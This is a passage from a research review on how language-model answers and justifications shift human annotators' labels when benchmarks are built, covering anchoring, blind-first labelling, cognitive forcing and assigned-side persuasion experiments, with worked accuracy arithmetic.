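Justifications can make labels both more accurate and more biased toward the model. If a model is right 80% of the time and its justifications make annotators 10 percentage points more likely to choose its answer on every item, accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 80 more labels are right and 20 more are wrong, and all 20 new errors match the model's answers.

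*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern that might reflect bias from explanations. Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers found no evidence that the explanations' effect depended on whether the advice was correct, and they warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

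To show that workers' judgment is biased, a study must also show that they changed their answers more than the argument justified. One way to test this is to give people advice that contains no relevant information. In a hiring experiment with 528 people, Wilson, Sim and colleagues simulated AI models that preferred candidates of a particular race. Participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed a severely biased AI's picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). A candidate's race is irrelevant to the quality of an application, so it is hard to argue that participants changed their choices because they had learned something useful from the AI.

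Researchers can also randomly assign a model to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in live chats, which probably persuade better than a fixed text beside a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose one of two answers on a quiz that paid them for being right. They chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, they were more accurate when the model argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

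Human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, were almost as good as Claude at arguing for right answers (85.1%) but clearly worse at arguing for wrong ones (35.4%). An analysis of the chats suggests that Claude's advantage may come from using language that expresses more conviction. If so, this is the kind of persuasion critics fear, since a text can sound certain even when it is false.

By these standards, the labelling evidence is incomplete. Beck and colleagues had reference labels but no unassisted group, so they could count errors but not measure how much the AI changed the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had an unassisted group but no reference labels, because its tasks were subjective. Danry and colleagues come closest to showing bias, since wrong verdicts with reasons left people's ratings less accurate than before. But that result depends on the reference labels being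 right. For example, the paper lists as true the trivia statement that the black box in a plane is black, and treats as deceptive the explanation that black boxes are bright orange so that searchers can find them after a crash. Black boxes are in fact orange, so a participant who believed the explanation would have been right but counted as misled.

For everyday-knowledge questions such as the talk-radio one, there may be no reference label. A worker who switches to "bedroom" after reading that a bedroom is private has perhaps noticed something relevant, and no one can prove the new answer wrong. But the same worker might have switched away from "bedroom" after reading GPT-4o's text against it. If so, the label depends partly on which text the worker saw.

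## The case for showing justifications only after an independent judgment

People who hold the third view accept that a justification can mislead workers, but think the damage depends on when and how workers see it. Besides having workers label first, a project can hide the model's answer, offer help only on certain items, or require workers to give a reason before changing a label.

### Labelling first and seeing the model's output later

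In blind-first labelling, a worker submits an answer before the task page shows the model's answer, its justification or both. The worker can then keep or change the answer, and the project stores both versions. The builder has to decide which version becomes the benchmark label. The first answers are independent of the model but include mistakes that a justification might have corrected. The second answers include the corrections, but also any new mistakes by workers who abandoned a right answer.

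Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, took this approach at the language-learning company Duolingo, though a different person did the second step. Their dataset has short sentences in 11 languages, labelled yes or no for nine attributes of the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. One trained annotator per language labelled the sentences without seeing model output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the labels that differed from a model's, plus a random selection, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

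The team delayed showing the model's output because of earlier findings on anchoring, including those in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. No comparison group saw the output from the start, so the project shows that the procedure is practical but not that it improves labels. The annotators also weren't entirely free of model influence, since they followed guidelines that experts had refined with GPT-4o's help.

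Reviewing disagreements with a model also favours that model. When a label can only be yes or no, an expert who overturns the annotator on a disputed sentence always moves the label to the model's answer. Each change may be correct, but this kind of review misses the mistakes that the annotator and the model share. Suppose an annotator mislabels 20 of 1,000 sentences and the model makes the same mistake on 5 of them. A perfect review of every disagreement corrects 15 labels and leaves 5 wrong. The model's answers on those 5 are scored as correct, and only the random checks can catch the errors.

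Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also helped to choose the sentences. The team selected about two sentences on which Claude disagreed with older labels for every one on which it agreed. They later scored Claude on the same set, where it led on five of the nine attributes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers Claude's scores, because the sentences on which it disagreed with the older labels may be unusually hard for it.

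### Whether answering first reduces overreliance

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early experiment on this question in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested "cognitive forcing", which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. They analysed the answers of 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste, but included no written argument.

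Some workers saw all this immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making a choice they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The table combines these three forcing designs.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI output shown at once | AI output with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
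| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing prevented some of the harm, but workers with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy compared with showing the output at once, seemingly because workers accepted fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, workers chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its output at once and about 67% with a forcing step.

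The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment is no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. But only answering first gives the builder an unassisted label. If the workers who chose first did about as well as the other two groups, many of them must have abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's. Automation bias or persuasion could explain this, since answering first prevents neither.

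*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 dog X-rays. An AI flagged findings and gave confidence scores, but no reasons. The eleven radiologists who saw its output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, while the eight who made a provisional diagnosis first reported 65%.

On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the group that diagnosed first was slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). These differences are small for so few participants. The more striking result is how rarely the radiologists changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. A first label can evidently become an anchor of its own, though experienced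 radiologists may also have had good reason to trust their own reading. For a benchmark builder, a second pass that changes almost nothing is poor value, even if it is quick. (The group that diagnosed first took no longer overall.)

More generally, results conflict on whether people do better when they answer before seeing an AI's output. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the effect of the order "not entirely clear". It cites a study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved people's performance with an AI, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. Crowdworkers may also respond differently from radiologists. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* suggests that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible to a model's suggestions.

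Blind first labels may also become less independent during a session. A worker who sees a justification after every question could carry its reasoning into the next "unassisted" label, as people in *Prompting in the Dark* seem to have done when they labelled new tweets by hand. The simplest protection is to collect all the first labels before showing anyone any model output, although workers must then reread each question.

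### Using a second person instead of a second look

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which nobody has to reconsider a judgment. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, also working without AI output, decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting false headlines, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

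People who disagreed with the AI's advice were reluctant to change their minds. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

This procedure works well for a hospital but less well for a benchmark. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the procedure gained more than it lost. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Although nobody was anchored, the AI's answer in effect counted as a vote on the label. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI and the label were both wrong, they matched. A benchmark builder who wants to score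 that model would do better to leave out its vote and have the second person settle disagreements between two workers.

The procedure needed a second person for between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues also compared it with 16 conditions that paired the AI's advice with an explanation. It was more accurate than 11 of them, similar to two and less accurate than three. The three worse results all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, close to chance. Blind-first labelling has the same limit on specialised benchmarks, because an independent label adds little information if the labeller is guessing.

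### Hiding the model's answer

A project can also show workers some of the model's output but hide its conclusion. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), annotators chose a propaganda technique for a whole tweet. They saw phrases a language model had picked out, each with a suggested label, but not the model's label for the tweet. This saves them from searching the text, but an annotator who sees only one phrase, marked with one technique, can easily guess the hidden label. The highlighted phrases also direct annotators' attention, so they may overlook a phrase the model missed.

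In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two education experts label tutors' remarks to students without seeing any model's predictions. The researchers wanted to improve a codebook, the written rules for sorting the remarks into 30 categories. Six language models first labelled 6,595 remarks. The experts then labelled 120 of the remarks on which the models disagreed, and wrote a reason for each label. They were also not shown which category had led the researchers to select each remark. Another language model then rewrote the codebook using the experts' labels and reasons.

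The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks and comparing their combined labels with the experts' agreed ones. Accuracy was 64.9% with the codebook based on the blind labels and 57.8% with the one the experts developed over six months. In another version of the process, the experts reviewed a model's proposed changes to the codebook and could accept, reject or edit them. Accuracy was then 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on how unreviewed entries were handled, about the same as the 53.4% for the original codebook.

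The experiment can't show that seeing the model's proposals spoiled the experts' judgment. Each expert spent 2.8 hours on the blind labelling and 0.9 hours on the editing, and the two tasks collected different information from them. The percentages also measure how well models used the codebooks, not how accurately the experts labelled. And because the researchers chose remarks on which the models disagreed, the experts had no chance to correct a mistake that all six models made.

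Never showing labelers the model's justifications protects the labels from its influence, but the labelers also lose its help. In this project, people instead helped the model by writing reasons for it to learn from.

### Showing help on only some items

Selective display limits the model's influence to part of the benchmark, and how the project selects items determines which part. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) selected items by model disagreement when building a benchmark from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. Two models transcribed each field, such as a doctor's name or address. If they agreed, the project accepted their reading without human review. Otherwise, a person saw the scanned page with both readings, which Yi argues causes less anchoring than a single suggestion. A second pair of models and another reviewer repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled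 the remaining differences. Agreement between models settled more than 85% of the 13,595 fields.

In a test on one page, this procedure let through a misreading of the name "Taibout", which the printer had split across two lines with a hyphen. Both models in the first pair read "Taitbout", so no person checked it. The second pair offered "Taitbout" and "Taihout", both wrong, and the reviewer picked "Taitbout". Transcriptions that two people had made without any model's help revealed the error.

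For the full benchmark, Yi had a person check 60 of the automatically accepted fields. The person found no errors, but a sample of 60 cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. The project had also dropped 150 of its 210 columns of text, partly because agreement between the models was low, and dropping them may have made the benchmark easier.

Another rule is to offer help where confidence is low, but this can mean showing workers the model's output where it is least reliable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence items, of which the model got only 46 right. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 items and by 5.3 points on the other 76, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers interpret the difference between the gains as overreliance, but some difference would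 appear even without it, because the top two answers always included the right one when the model's first choice was right and might not have when it was wrong.

A builder could instead offer justifications only where workers disagree, so that the model does not influence answers to questions people settle easily. This does not help when most workers share a misunderstanding, as they did with purchased electricity in the emissions experiment. On everyday-knowledge questions, disputed items are also likely to have no clearly right answer, so a justification for one option could decide the label.

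### Requiring a reason for a change

Requiring a reason might stop workers from switching to the model's answer just because they have seen it. McDonnell and colleagues found that workers judged web pages more accurately when they had to supply supporting excerpts, but that rule applied to every judgment. If only changes require a reason, keeping the first label is easier than changing it. Workers in the emissions experiment rejected fewer of the AI's values when they had to type in a replacement, and workers who have to explain a change may similarly leave their own mistakes in place.

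Asking for a reason whether or not the worker changes the label removes this imbalance, but it takes more time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes how too little friction fails to make people think, while too much adds to their mental load and can worsen their performance. A worker can also meet the requirement by paraphrasing the justification on the screen. Asking for something checkable, such as a line from the passage or a calculation, would make this harder, but a question about where to listen to talk radio has nothing like that to cite.

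Workers may also treat the request to reconsider as a hint. If the task page returns only the questions on which the model disagreed with them, they will soon learn that a returned question probably means they were wrong. Returning some questions on which the model agreed would make the hint less reliable. Returning others with no model output would show how many labels change just because workers were asked to reconsider.

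## Whether the justification adds anything to the model's answer, and what happens when the model is wrong

A worker who reads a model's justification usually sees the model's answer too, and the answer alone may account for most of the effect. To separate the effects of the two, an experiment needs one group that sees no model output, one that sees only the answer, and one that sees the answer with a justification. It also needs to report results separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong.

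### How gains and losses add up

Suppose a model is right on a share *m* of the items. Any change in workers' overall accuracy is then

*m* × (change on items the model gets right) + (1 − *m*) × (change on items the model gets wrong).

This accounting identity generalises the earlier formula for acceptance rates, and it holds for every task and every form of assistance. Assistance typically brings a gain of *G* points where the model is right and a loss of *L* points where it is wrong. These cancel out when *m* × *G* = (1 − *m*) × *L*, which gives a break-even point of

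*m* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the assistance raises accuracy by 10 points on items the model gets right and lowers it by 30 points on items the model gets wrong, the model must be right on more than 30/40 = 75% of items for overall accuracy to improve. Accuracy rises by 8 − 6 = 2 points if the model is right 80% of the time, and falls by 12 − 6 = 6 points if it is right 60% of the time.

The meal experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos is a real example, although its AI showed estimates without a written argument. Its averages imply that seeing the AI's output immediately raised people's accuracy by about 32 points on meals the AI got right and lowered it by 41 points on meals it got wrong. At those rates, the output improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 56% of meals. The simulated AI was right on 75%, so people did better overall. If it had been right on half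 and people had responded the same way, they would have done worse overall.

A study's headline accuracy thus depends on how often its designers let the model be wrong. Many designers choose items that the model often gets wrong, because otherwise they would have few errors to study. Someone planning to use a model that is right 90% of the time would need to recombine the two separate changes from such a study with *m* = 0.9. This assumes that the changes stay the same on a different mix of items, which they may not.

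### Adding an explanation to a label

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared all three groups on actual labelling tasks. Some workers saw no model output, some saw a language model's label, and some saw the label with the model's explanation. In one task, workers read sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, stance detection, they decided what position a text takes on a topic.

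On the sentence pairs, workers who saw labels and explanations were more accurate than the other two groups, according to a summary by Megagon Labs, the research lab behind the study. On stance detection, the three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers also split the results by whether the model was right. When it was right, workers were more accurate if they saw its label, and more accurate still if they also saw the explanation. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no further difference.

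The label and the explanation therefore require different levels of model accuracy to be worth showing. Showing workers the label helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the model is right often enough. Adding an explanation to the label brought a further gain and no detectable loss. If the loss really were zero, adding explanations could not lower accuracy further, however bad the model was. But a modest loss may have gone undetected, and Danry and colleagues found that reasons made wrong verdicts on news headlines more persuasive. Their participants had only the headline to go on, whereas an SNLI worker can compare the explanation with both sentences on the screen.

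This result is awkward for the procedure that Wang and colleagues were developing, in which a second model estimates which labels are likely to be wrong and people relabel only those. That saves people from redoing correct labels, but it also lowers *m* for the items they see. If the second model works well, people will see the first model's labels mostly where they do harm. Anyone who uses this kind of filter therefore has good reason to hide the first model's labels on the items it selects.

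### Showing the answer and then the explanation

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three studies, two with visual puzzles and one with LSAT questions. The participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects, not crowdworkers, and they earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles from the RAVEN dataset. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. Students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs, then saw an explanation and could revise again. For about half of the puzzles, the explanation was written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the rest, it was a heatmap showing which parts of the image most affected the answer of another model, DCNet.

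| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI output | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the answer raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 points but didn't make them more confident. Adding the explanation raised only their confidence, by a small but statistically significant amount. This increase matters for any project that uses workers' confidence to decide which labels to recheck.

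Students' accuracy barely changed after the explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the unchanged total was not the result of gains on some puzzles offsetting losses on others. When the AI was wrong, students were right in 33 of 98 trials both before and after the explanation. When it was right, they were right in 70 of 108 trials before and 67 after.

The staged design gives explanations less chance to change answers than a labelling page would. Students saw the AI's answer before its explanation, so those whom the answer alone could sway had already switched, and the rest had already decided not to. Students who were more confident in their first answer were also less likely to switch. When that answer differed from the AI's, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time if it was 5. A crowdworker who sees an answer and its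 justification together has not already committed to an answer.

### Twenty students per group

The second study avoided this problem by giving each group one kind of help from the start. It split 100 students into five groups, and each student attempted ten hard puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students without help were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with help were right between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the four kinds of help was significantly better than another, so Claude's explanations again added nothing measurable to the answer.

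Students who saw Claude's explanations accepted 84.2% of its correct answers. When Claude was wrong, they still found the correct answer in only 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). A group that saw the AI's probability for each option did so in 30 of 80, though the differences between the groups in this rate narrowly missed significance. Those two groups also had different AI models and different sets of puzzles, because the researchers had to find, for each model, four puzzles it got wrong, so the gap may partly reflect differences in puzzle difficulty.

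Claude's wrong answers may have done harm, since the 16.2% is below the 24.6% that students managed unaided. But the unaided figure covers all of that group's puzzles, and puzzles that an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too. Calculating any loss would require unaided results on the same four puzzles.

### LSAT questions

The third study is the one mentioned earlier that found a large benefit from explanations. It had 80 students in four groups, each answering ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 got six of them right, so we can check the identity against the reported totals by adding 60% of the agreement rate to 40% of the recovery rate.

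| What students saw | Accepted right AI answers | Error recovery | Accuracy from the identity | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer with ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| The answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| The answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

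All four totals agree. The identity also shows where the 24-point advantage of ChatGPT-5's explanations came from. Students accepted 26.7 percentage points more of its right answers, which added 16 points, and recovered from 20 percentage points more of its wrong ones, which added 8. Since both changes are gains, explanations would beat the bare answer however accurate the model was, if these rates held elsewhere.

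This is the best result for justifications in any of these experiments, but it rests on few observations. Twenty students saw four wrong answers each, so the difference in error recovery is 38 successes against 22, on the same few questions. A single explanation whose mistake was easy to spot could have produced much of that difference. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. The difference in overall accuracy is more reliable because it is large and uses all ten questions.

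No group answered the LSAT questions without AI help, so the study can show what the explanation added to the answer, but not whether students did better than they would have alone. If unaided students would have averaged 30% on the four questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, then seeing a wrong answer with an explanation helped them, but if they would have averaged 60%, it misled them.

The 52.5% of cases without recovery also include students who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong option, which is not overreliance. In benchmark labelling, such an error would make the label wrong but would not favour the model that gave the advice. A study of benchmark labels should count these errors separately from overreliance.

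Students rated the explanations for clarity, understanding and trust, but these ratings did not reliably show how much the explanations helped. ChatGPT-5's explanations scored highest on all three for the LSAT questions, where they helped most. But students also gave Claude's puzzle explanations 4.10 out of 5 for understanding, and those had no measurable effect on accuracy. A participant in *Prompting in the Dark* likewise thought that GPT's explanations might improve the accuracy of human annotation. People may find it hard to tell whether a clear explanation has improved their answer.

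### A justification without the answer

An earlier experiment with crowdworkers tested the opposite arrangement, an explanation with no stated answer. *E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small language model that judges whether a claim is true and writes a sentence or so explaining why. The claims came from FEVER, a collection of rewritten Wikipedia sentences, some altered to be false. Mechanical Turk workers marked each claim true or false and wrote a reason. One version of the task showed only the claim, and another added E-BART's explanation but not its verdict. Ten workers judged each of 52 claims, half of them false.

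| | Claim only | Claim with E-BART's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims judged correctly | 138 of 260 (53%) | 167 of 260 (64%) |
| True claims judged correctly | 226 of 260 (87%) | 213 of 260 (82%) |
| All judgments | 364 of 520 (70%) | 380 of 520 (73%) |
| Majority votes that were right | 43 of 52 (83%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |

With explanations, workers caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones. Roitero, Soprano and Demartini (2022), in *A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements*, conclude that explanations make people both better at spotting misinformation and more sceptical. The counts support the second conclusion better. Signal-detection theory separates people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by *d′*, from their readiness to answer "false". Calculated from these counts, *d′* rises only from 1.20 to 1.28, while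 the number of "false" answers rises from 172 to 214.

One of E-BART's explanations shows how this can happen. It was for the true claim that CBS aired the series *The Millers*. The explanation confirmed that the series aired on CBS, then added that "it does not say" whether CBS was the network that aired it. A worker could easily take that as a reason to doubt the claim.

The benefit therefore depends on how many claims are false. The explanations raised accuracy by 11.2 points on false claims and lowered it by 5 points on true ones. By the same identity, they would lower overall accuracy in any set where fewer than 31% of the claims were false.

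Brand and colleagues report statistically significant improvements in both individual judgments and majority votes. By a rough calculation from the counts, however, chance alone would produce a gap in individual accuracy this large about a quarter of the time. The test may instead have detected the shift toward "false". *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis that reports the same experiment with two further versions of the task, also gives a significant difference between two versions that both had 64% individual accuracy.

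Majority voting changed the effect of the explanations, which matters for benchmarks. With explanations, workers were 5 points less accurate on true claims, but the majority was right on all 26 with or without them, because even 82% is far above half. On false claims, workers had been split almost evenly without explanations, so a modest shift reversed the majority on at least four. A misleading justification would likewise do the most damage on items where workers were already divided.

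In one of the further versions, workers saw the explanation that came with the dataset. The thesis attributes these explanations to GPT-3 in one place and to humans in another. Individual accuracy was 64% and majority votes were right 65% of the time, both lower than with no explanation. Some of the explanations were wrong. In one, Henry III of France is elected monarch of Poland-Lithuania at the age of two, although the evidence beside it gives his birth year as 1551 and his election as 1573. When workers saw both explanations, individual accuracy was again 64%, and majority votes were right 71% of the time. Some of the differences may come from the claims, since the researchers had to replace those whose two explanations were identical.

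Neither publication reports workers' judgments separately for E-BART's correct and incorrect verdicts. E-BART was right on about 87% of a larger set of such claims, so most explanations in the experiment probably supported a correct verdict. The results therefore show little about how E-BART's mistakes affected workers' judgments.

### Why arguments and puzzles might differ

Explanations helped the students a lot with the LSAT but not at all with the puzzles. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests that the format matters. Students can compare an explanation with an LSAT question sentence by sentence because both are text, but they have to translate a written explanation of a grid of shapes back into a picture before they can check it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

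It would also fit the difference that Megagon Labs reports between sentence pairs and stance detection. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a young family enjoying the waves at their feet, and the second says that a couple are taking their child to the beach for the first time. E-BART's explanation is that enjoying the waves does not imply a first visit. A worker who had overlooked "for the first time" can confirm this quickly. In stance detection, whether a text is for or against something often depends on its tone, and an explanation can only offer another reading of the text.

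But format cannot be the full explanation. The expert explanations were also short texts about the same LSAT questions, and accuracy with them was only 7 points higher than with the answer alone, compared with 24 points higher with ChatGPT-5's. The prompts may matter more. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the choice it thought best. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on every answer choice, describing its content and how it related to the question. The LSAT result may therefore be evidence for justifications that discuss every option, and citing it in support of justifications that argue for only one would be risky.

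The same prompt suggests a less interesting explanation. The researchers paid in shekels and required participants to have sufficient English, so many students were probably reading dense legal-style questions in a second language. A plain restatement of each option would help them even if it contained no argument. Crowdworkers who are native English speakers might gain less.

The explanations also differed in quality. Claude sometimes miscounted the shapes, and the researchers then added the correct numbers to its prompt. They acknowledge that their studies cannot show whether the task, the model or the explanations made the difference, because all three changed at once.

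### Stronger models

Newer models outperform all the ones in these experiments. E-BART, for example, had about 375 million parameters and took five hours to train on a single graphics card. The finding that explanations do not help with visual puzzles is the most likely to be out of date. A model that describes pictures reliably would give people more accurate explanations to check, although they would still have to compare a text with an image.

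A stronger model also changes the weights in the identity, and this can make human review counterproductive. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations rejected 10.8% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. They improve on simply copying the model only if

(1 − *m*) × 47.5 > *m* × 10.8,

which means that *m* must be below about 81%. At the study's 60%, they beat the model by 12.5 points. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of 87%, so their corrections would add fewer right labels than their mistaken objections removed. A benchmark builder still cannot just copy the answers of a model that the benchmark is supposed to score.

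These rates would probably change. With better explanations, people may reject fewer right answers. They may also correct fewer wrong ones, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too, and its arguments for the wrong option are likely to be more convincing. The model's stated confidence may be of little help in spotting these errors, since ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to wrong answers on the LSAT questions.

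None of these experiments varied the model's strength while keeping the task the same, so it is still unclear how error recovery changes as models improve. This is also becoming harder to study with naturally occurring mistakes, because better models make fewer of them. Each student in the LSAT study saw four wrong answers in ten questions. With a model that was right 95% of the time, a worker would have to label about 80 questions to see as many.

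## Whether a justification for every answer option removes the bias

A one-sided justification gives workers reasons for the model's answer and none for the others. Justifying every option seems to fix this, because workers can't tell which answer the model chose and any advantage from fluent writing goes to all the options. Workers can then choose the option with the best reasons.

This argument implicitly assumes that the justification for the true answer is at least as persuasive as those for the false ones. For a question with two options, let *b* be a worker's initial leaning toward the true answer, *t* the persuasive force of the justification for it, and *f* the persuasive force of the justification for the false answer. If these add up, the worker ends with one of the following leanings.

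| What the worker sees | Final leaning toward the true answer |
|---|---|
| No justification | *b* |
| A one-sided justification from a model that is right | *b* + *t* |
| A one-sided justification from a model that is wrong | *b* − *f* |
| A justification for each option | *b* + *t* − *f* |

When workers see both arguments, their accuracy no longer depends on whether the model was right, which is what supporters of balance want. But they do better than with no justification only if the argument for the right answer raises accuracy (by *t*) more than the argument for the wrong answer lowers it (by *f*). Compared with a one-sided justification, balance lowers accuracy by *f* on items the model gets right and raises it by *t* on items it gets wrong. An accurate model gets most items right, so balance may lower overall accuracy even when *t* is larger than *f*.

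Giving a justification for every answer option can still leave a bias, because the justifications may not sway crowdworkers equally. An unlikely answer has more room to gain plausibility from an argument than a likely one, which most people already accept. A model may also argue better for the answer it favours, even when that answer is wrong. Extra options worsen the problem because each one adds a text to read, and on a five-option question, four of the five texts support a wrong answer.

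### Arguments about everyday situations

Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025), in *Everything is Plausible*, measured how such arguments affect judgments of everyday situations. This is the GPT-4o experiment described earlier under the paper's later title, *Arguments that Alter Minds*. For each of 100 questions, half from Social IQa and half from CommonsenseQA, they used the benchmark label and a randomly picked wrong option. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of these 200 answers. They chose GPT-4o because, in a small trial with texts from four models, four people most often picked its texts as the best and most believable.

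Crowdworkers on Prolific then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. For each answer, five workers saw the argument for it, five saw the argument against it, and five saw both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The researchers reused 1,000 ratings from their 2024 study for the condition without arguments. The last column of the table shows the average rating for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones.

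| Benchmark | Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social IQa | For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Social IQa | Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Social IQa | Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| CommonsenseQA | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| CommonsenseQA | For | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | Against | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
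| CommonsenseQA | Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

When raters saw both arguments, the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers was 45% smaller on Social IQa and 25% smaller on CommonsenseQA. The rows marked "For" are closer to a justification for every option, since each option would come with a text in its favour. In those rows, the gap was 41% smaller on Social IQa and 46% smaller on CommonsenseQA, though correct answers still scored higher on average.

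A smaller gap in plausibility between the top two options probably means a closer vote, and in a close vote a small influence can change the label. In their 2024 study, Palta and colleagues also asked people to choose the best option from the full list. The smaller the gap, the smaller the share of votes that went to the top option, with a correlation of about 0.4.

The gap is only indirect evidence about labelling, because each rater in the experiment judged one answer at a time and could not compare justifications side by side. Someone who reads a fluent argument for "bedroom" next to equally fluent arguments for four other places may realise that the model can argue for anything, and discount them all.

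### Why correct answers lost ground

Correct answers scored lower when raters saw an argument in their favour, which is the strangest result in the table. Palta and colleagues suggest that such an argument "undersells" a very likely answer. In the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, listeners expect speakers to make the strongest claim they can support, so someone who argues that an answer is plausible may seem to admit that it is only plausible. For example, one question was where a teacher played an upright piano while explaining a song to students. GPT-4o's justification was that a music room is a common place for a school to keep a piano, and the average rating for "music room" fell by a full point.

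The drop may instead reflect a difference between the two groups of raters. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and if the later raters used the top of the scale less often, correct answers would have scored lower whatever text came with them. Language models that rated the same answers with and without arguments showed no such drop. OpenAI's models, for example, rated correct answers about a quarter of a point higher when they saw a supporting argument. But models may respond to arguments differently from people, so this doesn't settle whether the groups differed. On Social IQa, the change in people's ratings with supporting arguments fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.069).

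Comparing the new conditions with one another avoids this problem, because their ratings all come from the same study. On Social IQa, correct answers scored 1.12 points higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them, and wrong answers 0.96 points higher. On CommonsenseQA, the differences were 0.63 and 0.90. GPT-4o could thus shift people's judgment of everyday situations by about one point on a five-point scale, depending on which side the researchers told it to take.

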